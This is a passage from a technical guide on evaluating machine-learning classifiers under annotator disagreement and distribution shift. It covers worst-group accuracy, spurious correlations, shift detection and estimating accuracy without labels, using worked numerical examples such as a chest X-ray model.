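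A tester can find out which approach fits by giving annotators more time and clearer instructions. If they then agree, the disagreement was noise. If they agree only after seeing a fuller record than the model gets, the answer they settle on should become the label, but even the best model may be unable to reach 100% accuracy from its more limited input. If they still disagree after both steps, the labels should record the disagreement.

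Either way, the dataset should keep every vote. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged gradable. To compare models with individual dermatologists, the researchers had to reconstruct from the public data who had given which diagnosis. They could use only 78 of the cases, which were more ambiguous than the 240 they excluded.

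### Scoring against several annotators

The simplest score gives the model credit equal to the share of annotators who chose its answer. On an item with a 60/40 split, the more popular answer earns 0.6. Cross-entropy also takes the model's confidence into account:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of annotators who chose label y, and q(y) is the model's probability for it. On the 60/40 item, a model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.85 (lower is better), even though both have the same accuracy.

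To compare a model with people, a tester can leave out one annotator at a time and score both that annotator and the model against the rest. This treats the remaining annotators as equally reliable. *STABLEVAL* (2026) instead estimates the ambiguity of each item and a confusion matrix for each annotator, which shows who is strict or lenient.

Majority votes can also spoil calibration. If annotators split 60/40 on some items and the vote always favours the same answer, a model calibrated to the votes becomes almost certain of that answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a correction that needs only the voted labels, using about 25,000 skin images, each labelled by nine simulated dermatologists. The correction cut calibration error from 18.7% to 9.3% for one network, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for another. Real disagreement may be harder to correct, because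 the simulation ignored differences between images of the same condition.

### When the model should abstain

If nobody can improve the input, the model can decline to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the effect of declining with an accuracy-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases the model answers. In the example with 1,000 items, the best model can abstain on the 200 ambiguous ones and be 100% accurate at 80% coverage. If it must answer 920, it has to include 120 ambiguous ones and gets about 48 of them wrong, so its accuracy is 94.8%. An oracle that knew which answers would be correct could still reach 100% at that coverage, and Bayes error explains the whole 5.2-point gap.

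Real models have further gaps, and Rabanser and Papernot suggest a fix for each. A model too weak for the task needs more capacity, a small validation set needs more data, and a model facing distribution shift needs to be adapted to the new data. If the model is confident about the wrong cases, it needs a better confidence score, such as one that combines several models. Ordinary recalibration helps little, because it changes the scores but rarely their order, so the model still abstains on nearly the same cases.

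The threshold for abstaining depends on the losses assigned to a wrong answer and to a referral. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 3, answering a 60/40 case has an expected loss of 4, so the model should refer it. At 75/25, the expected loss of answering falls to 2.5, so it should answer. The loss assigned to a referral must account for whatever is needed to settle the case, since a radiologist who receives the same X-ray and nothing else may face the same 60/40 odds.

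## When a good average hides failing groups

Suppose three versions of the X-ray model score 80%, 85% and 90% on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. A new hospital can install only one and has no labelled images of its own. Choosing the 90% model makes sense if the three would rank in the same order on the new hospital's images. Even then, the model that does best overall may do worst for some groups of patients.

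### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found evidence in *Accuracy on the Line* that models usually keep their accuracy ranking when the data shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models for ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models for satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing world region.

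The line is straightest after a probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts each accuracy into the matching point on a standard normal distribution:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% gets 87%. Both lose accuracy, but the second model stays ahead. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, settings or training time usually moved it along the same line. Where such a line holds, the best model for shifted data can be chosen by its accuracy on familiar data.

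Relying on a spurious correlation should have the opposite effect, because it raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it elsewhere. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on such features, the line would slope downwards. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have often taken the upward slope as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, and disputes that inference.

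Miller and colleagues' theory assumes a simplified setting in which the shift moves the data in a random direction, independent of the models. With thousands of features, this direction is nearly at right angles to any one model's weights, so the shift affects all the models in much the same way. The argument fails if the shift changes a feature that some models rely on.

They also found exceptions. On the tumour slides, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. When they added random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. A tester who has labelled data from even one earlier shift should plot the candidate models' accuracy on it before assuming that their ranking will hold.

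### Why training picks up the background

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider a model that must tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Models use the background even when shape alone gives the right answer every time and the background adds no useful information. Nagarajan and colleagues studied simple linear classifiers to find out why, and identified two causes.

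They call one of them geometric skew. Training tends towards the classifier that separates all the examples by a fixed margin using the smallest weights. Separating more animals by shape takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more awkward cases. A classifier can avoid this cost by using the background for the typical animals and shape only for the few exceptions, such as cows on sand. Let ρ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the animals. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies:

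1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1

If ρ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background then lowers an animal's score by at least 1.2, so a cow that the classifier got right by a margin of 1 is misclassified as a camel. If ρ is 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05 and the background has little effect.

The other cause, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a limited time. At the first step, all examples have about the same influence. If the background matches the usual pattern in a share p of the examples, this step changes the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 90%. Later steps can undo this change, but they get smaller as the model fits the data better. The background's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so it would take about a million steps in total to reach half the influence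 that remains after 1,000.

To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Exact duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature.

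The X-ray model can therefore wrongly rely on the type of machine even if the disease is plainly visible in every image, so a tester should also count the training images that break the usual link between machine and disease.

### Searching for groups where better models do worse

The table shows how a good average can hide a failing group. It gives invented results for the three X-ray models on 1,000 images from the new hospital.

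| Model | Accuracy at familiar hospitals | On 700 of the new images | On the other 300 | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Over all 1,000 images the models keep their order, but on 300 of them the order is reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues designed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without knowing what the images have in common:

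1. Train many different models on the familiar data and measure their accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Run them all on the new data and record which models classify each image correctly.
3. Give each new image a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their weighted accuracy on the new data as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to the chosen subset size.
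4. Recalculate the correlation on the selected images with models that played no part in choosing them.

They used 60% of the models to select images, 20% to tune the selection and 20% for the final result. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect abnormal findings, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 new images and −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. The paper's appendix gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size, but −0.83 for one of 50,000.

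For each of the seven test sets, the next table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues list in their appendix with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| New data | All items | Selected items | Correlation, all | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected | Correlation, same number of hardest items |
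|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
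| Objects, from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Objects, drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

### Is the reversal real?

A search through 71,433 images for a subset with a negative correlation will probably find one, so finding one proves little. The stronger evidence is that the correlation stayed negative in models the search had not used. It would have disappeared there if the search had only exploited lucky guesses by particular models. For chest X-rays, it also stayed negative, though weaker, when the two sets of models came from different families of network. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, so the size of the subset can't explain the result.

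Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with the most often misclassified examples to rule out difficulty as the explanation. The comparison works well for the X-rays and online comments, where equally large sets of hard examples gave strongly positive correlations. It is less convincing for the wildlife photographs and the photo collection, where the hardest images also gave slightly negative correlations. For the fifth hospital and the sketches, the rank correlation on the selected images is positive, which weakens the claim that better models do worse there.

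Label errors could also contribute. If an image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. Comparing subsets with the hardest images doesn't rule this out.

The size of a subset also overstates how many patients are affected. In the invented example, adding 200 of the other 700 images to the 300 reversed ones gives a subset of 500 on which model A still beats model C, by 64% to 60%. The order is then reversed over half of the hospital's images, although only 300 images caused the reversal. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of OODSelect's developers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Her claim goes further than the OODSelect paper, which reports correlations across many models.

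The final check tested new models on reused images. The result shows a reversal among these X-rays, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether the next patient belongs to the affected group. The patients' records offer only partial clues. Pleural conditions (problems with the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The share with no abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so a simple difference in how common disease was can't explain the result.

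The evidence for hidden reversals is strong for chest X-rays and online comments, and mixed elsewhere. Most testers can't afford to train thousands of models, but Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets, which developers working on the same tasks can use as extra tests.

### Noisy labels and curved relations

Spurious features can make accuracy on familiar data correlate negatively with accuracy on shifted data, even over a whole test set, if the models also memorise wrong labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on the satellite images that Shi and colleagues had resampled to make region predict the label. When half the labels were noisy and the networks fitted every one, networks that were more accurate on familiar data did worse on shifted data. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still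 positive when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks prevented the models from memorising all the noisy labels.

A model can memorise a wrong label only by using details that have nothing to do with the class, and a shift may change those details. In a simulation where half the labels were noisy, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. This effect may be rare in practice, because Northcutt and colleagues estimated that popular test sets have an average of only about 3% wrong labels. Still, if reviewers find wrong labels in the training data and the model matches all of them, its accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy after a shift.

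When the mix of groups shifts, accuracy on the minority group doesn't always rise with accuracy on the majority. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image datasets in which 90% of the training examples came from one group and 10% from another, then tested them on equal numbers from both. Accuracy on the minority followed a curve when plotted against accuracy on the majority, and the curve bent more when the spurious correlation was stronger. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

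Suppose one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 94% and 50%. On familiar data, where the majority makes up 90% of examples, the second model has the higher average, 89.6% against 87%, but on the balanced test set it has the lower one, 72% against 75%. Reporting the two groups separately reveals the second model's weakness on the minority before the mix changes.

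### Testing by group

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a set of groups. The model that predicts disease whenever an X-ray comes from a portable machine classified 80% of patients correctly overall, but its worst-group accuracy was 0% with patients grouped by disease and machine.

A tester can look for such failures in four steps:

1. Before anyone sees the results, list the groups that matter. These should include patients who might suffer most from mistakes, and combinations of label and cue that break a suspected spurious correlation.
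2. Count the cases in each group. Recruit more where there are too few, or merge groups that would need the same remedy.
3. Report the number of cases and the accuracy for each group, with a confidence interval, and highlight the worst. For a disease, report recall and specificity as well.
4. Search part of the test data for groups that nobody named, then check any suspects on cases the search didn't use.

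Miller and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate the confidence interval. The 95% interval includes every true accuracy that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. If a model is right about 40 of 50 patients in a group, the interval runs from 66% to 90%.

The right way to search for unnamed groups depends on what the hospital has recorded. Salaudeen and colleagues mention tools such as Slice Finder and DivExplorer, which search combinations of recorded attributes, for example women over 70 with a pacemaker. These tools can't find a group defined by a feature that nobody recorded.

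Looking for unusual images is not a reliable substitute. Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP to select the new images that differed most from the training images, but the correlations were often positive and the method missed the reversals. They also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. For the wildlife photographs, the models suggested features such as frost, motion blur and glare, but the results were inconsistent. For medical images, it is better to have a specialist examine the suspect images and propose an explanation, then test it on new patients.

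### False alarms from small groups

Testing many groups will make some look bad by chance. Dividing patients by two sexes, four age bands, five hospitals and two types of machine creates 80 groups, with an average of 12.5 patients each in a test set of 1,000. If the model is equally good for everyone and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, we expect four false alarms. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%.

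The worst group's score is also misleadingly low. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 50 patients, its lowest group score will average about 81%, and there is a 70% chance that at least one group will score 82% or lower. A low worst score alone therefore doesn't show that the model performs worse on that group.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 groups and an overall rate of 5%, each test is allowed a rate of at most 0.25%. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a failing group, and how larger groups help.

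| Patients per group | Flag a group if it has at least | Chance of any false alarm among 20 sound groups | Chance of flagging a group with a true accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, no correction | 10 errors | 39% | 56% |
| 50, with correction | 13 errors | 2% | 19% |
| 300, with correction | 47 errors | 3% | 98% |

With 50 patients per group, the corrected test misses four out of five groups in which the model makes twice as many errors as it should, so passing it is weak evidence that the model is safe for a group. If recruiting more patients is impossible, the tester can use the looser rule to find groups that may be failing, then test only those groups on separate patients. If the looser rule flags two groups, the second test has to correct for two comparisons instead of 20.

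### Do special training methods help?

Researchers have developed many methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model to work on data from new sources. Each source, such as a hospital or a style of drawing, is a domain. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools all the training domains and minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead gives more weight to domains with larger errors, while CORAL makes the model's internal features have similar averages and covariances in every domain.

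*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under equal conditions. DomainBed, its test suite, contained seven image datasets, and the comparison involved training 45,900 networks. Average accuracy on unseen domains was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for the best method (CORAL) and 65.5% for the worst. On four common datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers. They suspect this was mainly because they used a larger network, altered the training images in more varied ways and tuned carefully.

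How developers chose a model's settings mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, and 63.8% when they chose them by leaving out one training domain at a time. Most of that gap comes from an artificial dataset of coloured digits, and on the other six datasets it is less than one point.

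A method called invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% on the coloured digits, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training, when settings were chosen using data from the test domain. Special methods may help when developers know what the shift will look like, but choosing settings this way uses information that a fair test should withhold.

Later work has mostly supported the main result, with some reservations about the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules don't properly address the risk of leakage from pretrained networks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which ordinary training was hard to beat. One of them reports that ERM++, its more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

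The most recent large comparison covers models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods on six datasets. They described the gains as marginal and found no method that was consistently best. One method, MBCD, was the best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ordinary training) but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

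Their results are more encouraging than that summary. On the motors, a method called MOOSA scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. MOOSA and two other methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten main comparisons that used several training domains, with MOOSA ahead by 1 to 8 points, although eight of these comparisons reuse the same two datasets. Even so, a model trained on data from the motors' test conditions scored 99.9%, so collecting data from the new setting may help far more than changing the training method.

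A developer considering a special training method should compare it with ordinary training, using the same network, image alterations and tuning budget for both. The comparison should include results for each group, because a method that gains two points on average can still lose ten in a small group.

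## Explaining a drop, and estimating it without labels

A model's accuracy at a new hospital can fall because the hospital has more of the difficult cases, or because the model does worse on cases of the same kind. The two causes need different fixes. If the hospital has labelled some of its images, a tester can work out how much each cause contributed. Without labels, the tester can only estimate the new accuracy, and every estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed.

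### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Suppose a version of the X-ray model has these results at its old hospital and a new one:

| | Share of images, old | Accuracy, old | Share of images, new | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machines | 80% | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| Portable machines | 20% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| All images | 100% | 90% | 100% | 76.5% |

Accuracy fell by 13.5 points. If we change the shares first and keep the old accuracies, we get 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5%, so the change in mix accounts for 7.5 points and lower accuracy on each type of image for the other 6. If we instead change the accuracies first, we get 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 60 = 86.4%, so the change in mix accounts for 9.9 points and lower accuracy for only 3.6.

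Both calculations are correct. Accuracy fell by 2 points on fixed-machine images and by 10 on portable ones, so these falls lower overall accuracy more when portable images are common. The calculations assign 2.4 points to different causes only because the mix of images and the accuracy on each type changed at the same time.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing accuracies on a third mix, made up of cases that are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of a case, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to:

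p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example, the shared mix is 68% fixed-machine and 32% portable images. The fall then has three parts, which add up to 13.5 points before rounding:

| Step | Accuracy | Points lost | Likely meaning if this part is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, at the old accuracies | 90.0% to 87.1% | 2.9 | Hard cases that training already covered are now more common |
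| Old accuracies to new ones, on the shared mix | 87.1% to 82.5% | 4.5 | The relation between input and label has changed |
| Shared mix to new mix, at the new accuracies | 82.5% to 76.5% | 6.0 | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training |

The mix therefore accounts for 9 points in total. Two other definitions of the shared mix in the paper would put the middle part at 4.3 or 4.8 points instead of 4.5. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the definition. They also warn that the split of the mix effect between the first and last parts can be arbitrary.

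The shared mix matters most when some cases are completely new. If the new hospital treats children and the old one never did, there is no accuracy on children from the old hospital to compare with. Children get no weight in the shared mix, so their effect appears only in the last part.

Cai and colleagues handle data that don't fall neatly into two types, such as photographs and long patient records, by training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. When there are equal numbers of each, they weight each old case by its predicted probability of being new, and each new case by its predicted probability of being old. Cases that could have come from either set get substantial weight, while those that clearly belong to one get little.

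Small samples limit all of this. If the new hospital labels 200 images, half of them portable, the 60% accuracy on portable images has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a fall from 70% is only just distinguishable from sampling noise.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If familiar hard cases have become more common, the developer already has examples and can give them more weight in training. If the new cases were missing from the training data, the developer has to collect examples of them. If the relation between input and label has changed, the developer needs new labels or an extra input that explains the difference.

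Cai and colleagues tried these repairs on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They first trained it on people in West Virginia, without education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between input and label. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, with no training data from Maryland.

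In another experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25. The largest part of the loss came from unfamiliar people, and training on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead included all ages but had too many young people, the part of the loss from familiar but hard cases grew, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers created these shifts themselves, so the experiments show that the method can find a known cause, but the causes of naturally occurring shifts are harder to check.

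The Maryland result also shows that a relation may appear to change only because the data leave something out. If a tester compared the two hospitals' patients by age alone, and the ages were the same, the whole 13.5-point drop would look like lower accuracy on the same kind of patient.

Reducing one part of an accuracy drop can also make another part worse. The training method DANN makes a network's internal features look alike in old and new data. On satellite images, it reduced the part of the drop due to unfamiliar features, as intended. But the relation between the features and the correct label changed more than it did with ordinary training, and accuracy on the new images was no better.

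An average loss can also hide larger losses in some subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a two-part split, then searches for subgroups with large losses and for the variables that explain them. A domain expert first sets the smallest group and the smallest loss worth reporting. With a minimum loss of 5 points, the search should report the 10-point fall on portable images and ignore the 2-point fall on the others.

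### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all, but the new inputs are available immediately. A two-sample test compares them with the old ones and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. These tests work well on single numbers but poorly on raw images, which each contain thousands of numbers.

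Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to reduce each image to a few numbers before testing for distribution shift. Using the probabilities from the existing classifier worked best overall. For each class, they compared the probabilities on old and new images with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of old images but only 70% of new ones score below 0.2, the gap at that score is 10 percentage points. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, so with ten classes and a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one p-value had to be below 0.5% for the test to detect a shift.

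The table shows how often this method detected simulated shifts in two collections of small images. The shifts included adding noise, rotating images and removing examples from one class.

| Size of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A common alternative is to train a classifier to separate old images from new ones and check whether it does better than guessing. With 100 images, this detected 21% of all the shifts, compared with 47% for the best method. With 10,000 images, it detected 67%, compared with 79% for the best method. All these tests work on a batch of images and cannot determine whether any single image is unfamiliar.

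### Harmless alarms and invisible failures

A detected shift may do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their test detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which makes no practical difference to a classifier.

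With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. The original X-ray model flagged 13.5% of patients. In two samples of a million patients each, a rise to 13.7% would have a p-value below 0.0001. With 500 patients in each sample, the same test would usually miss a rise of less than four percentage points.

The opposite error is more dangerous. These tests cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of the disease, and a test on the model's outputs can also miss a change in the images. Suppose a new scanner halves the model's recall to 45% and doubles its false-alarm rate to 10%. At 10% prevalence, the model flags 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 10% = 13.5% of patients, the same as before, but two in three flags are now false. A chart of the flag rate would miss this change, though a test on the full distribution of scores might detect it.

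Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether a detected shift is harmful by labelling the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with only one label for every hundred or thousand new images. Because the labelled cases are the most unusual ones, accuracy on them may underestimate overall accuracy. This method would also miss a new definition of the disease that affects ordinary-looking images.

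### Estimating a new prevalence

We can learn more from a change in the flag rate if we know why it changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model trained to find pneumonia when 0.1% of patients had it. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. If the only change is that pneumonia is more common, and it looks the same as before, the flag rate is enough to estimate how common it is.

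Let π be the new prevalence, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. As in the formula for precision, the share of patients flagged is:

flag rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

Under label shift r and f stay the same, so we can solve for the prevalence:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the original X-ray model, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, flags 22% of patients at the new hospital. The estimated prevalence is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%, twice the old figure. With several classes, the confusion matrix gives one such equation per class, and solving them together gives all the new class frequencies.

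Lipton and colleagues list three conditions. The shift must be a label shift, the old data must contain every class found in the new data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means recall must differ from the false-alarm rate. The model doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated, but a weak one gives noisier estimates. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the 20% estimate is 1.5 points, before counting uncertainty in r and f. For a model with 60% recall and 30% false alarms, the standard error would be 5 points.

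The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a prevalence of −1% when the flag rate is 4%. Sampling error might explain that in a small sample, but in a large one a negative estimate means the model's recall or false-alarm rate has changed.

### Two explanations for one flag rate

A 22% flag rate is also what we would see if prevalence stayed at 10% and the false-alarm rate rose to about 14%, perhaps because of a new scanner:

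| | More disease | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 14.4% |
| Flag rate | 22% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 86% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 41% |

The hospital cannot tell the two cases apart from the flag rate alone. In the first case, it should correct the model's probabilities for the higher prevalence. In the second, the same correction would raise every patient's estimated risk when the model already gives too many false alarms.

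Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check. The tester weights the old diseased cases by 2 (20%/10%) and the old healthy ones by 0.89 (80%/90%), then compares their features or scores with those of the new patients. If the two sets clearly differ, something besides prevalence has changed. If they match, label shift is plausible but not proven, because another change could produce the same images.

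Labelling 50 randomly chosen alarms would settle the question more directly. We would expect about 41 to be correct if the disease has become more common, and about 20 if the model is raising more false alarms. Lipton and colleagues also advise against correcting for prevalence by default where it changes only occasionally, because an unnecessary correction can make the model worse.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

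Researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, a task Yu and colleagues call performance prediction. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, where confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. This estimate is usually too high, because modern networks tend to be overconfident and recalibrating them on old data often doesn't fix their confidence on new data.

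Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from the old distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves exactly that share of the old cases below it.
3. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold.

The X-ray model made 55 errors on its 1,000 test patients, so the tester would set the threshold just above the 55 least confident predictions. If the predictions for 120 of 1,000 new patients fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The estimate is right as long as the number of predictions below the threshold still matches the number of errors after the shift, even if some of those predictions are correct.

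The estimates are often close to the true accuracy. With one type of network, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points for natural changes to ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The error was 2.7 points on satellite images and 7.1 on online comments. It was much larger when the classes kept their names but contained new kinds of objects, as if a model trained on some breeds of dog had to recognise others. On four datasets of this type, the average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, compared with 22 to 30 for average confidence.

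A simplified model in the paper suggests why the threshold works in some cases and fails in others. Each input has one reliable feature and one spurious feature. The threshold gives the right accuracy if only the spurious correlation changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature becomes weaker. It might similarly overestimate an X-ray model's accuracy on the early-stage disease in a screening programme.

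Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. Even someone who knew the old data and the new inputs completely could not work out the new accuracy without an assumption that fixes the correct label probabilities for those inputs. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions give different answers from the same data, so a method that is right under one will be wrong under the other.

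In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift*, Moreo (2025) proves that estimating accuracy, estimating prevalence and calibrating a model are equivalent problems under shift, in that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. For example, if the model's probabilities were calibrated on the new patients, their average would equal the prevalence and the average confidence would equal the accuracy. A developer who can't recalibrate a model for a new hospital therefore can't avoid the difficulty by estimating its accuracy instead.

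### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach compares several models with one another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the finding of Miller and colleagues that models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data often lie on a straight line. Measuring that line requires labels for the shifted data, so the paper uses how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels.

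Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of neural networks on familiar and new data. When the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lay on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of networks also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit the agreement line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

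For example, two X-ray models might agree on 92% of familiar images and 82% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 88% and 75%. After the probit transformation, the line through these points has a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −0.56. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar images then has an estimated accuracy of 78% on the new ones. In practice a tester would use many more pairs, since a straight line fits any two points exactly.

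The table shows average errors for a refined version of this method and for the confidence threshold, in percentage points.

| New data | Do agreement rates lie on a line? | Error using agreement | Error using the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (small photographs, collected again) | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | Yes | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
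| Satellite images from later years | Yes | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | No | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | No | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The great advantage of agreement is that a tester can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, and if they don't, the tester knows not to trust the estimate. This check isn't perfect. Baek and colleagues state that the error is at most 2 points where the line holds, but their table reports 3.9 points for CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes of the two lines differed measurably.

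The method also works only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. Nobody had a full explanation of why the two lines match for neural networks, so they may not match after the next shift. If all the networks have learned to treat a portable machine as a sign of disease, they may agree with one another and all be wrong.

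A developer with only one network can use copies saved during its training. With these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

### Newer methods and the value of a few labels

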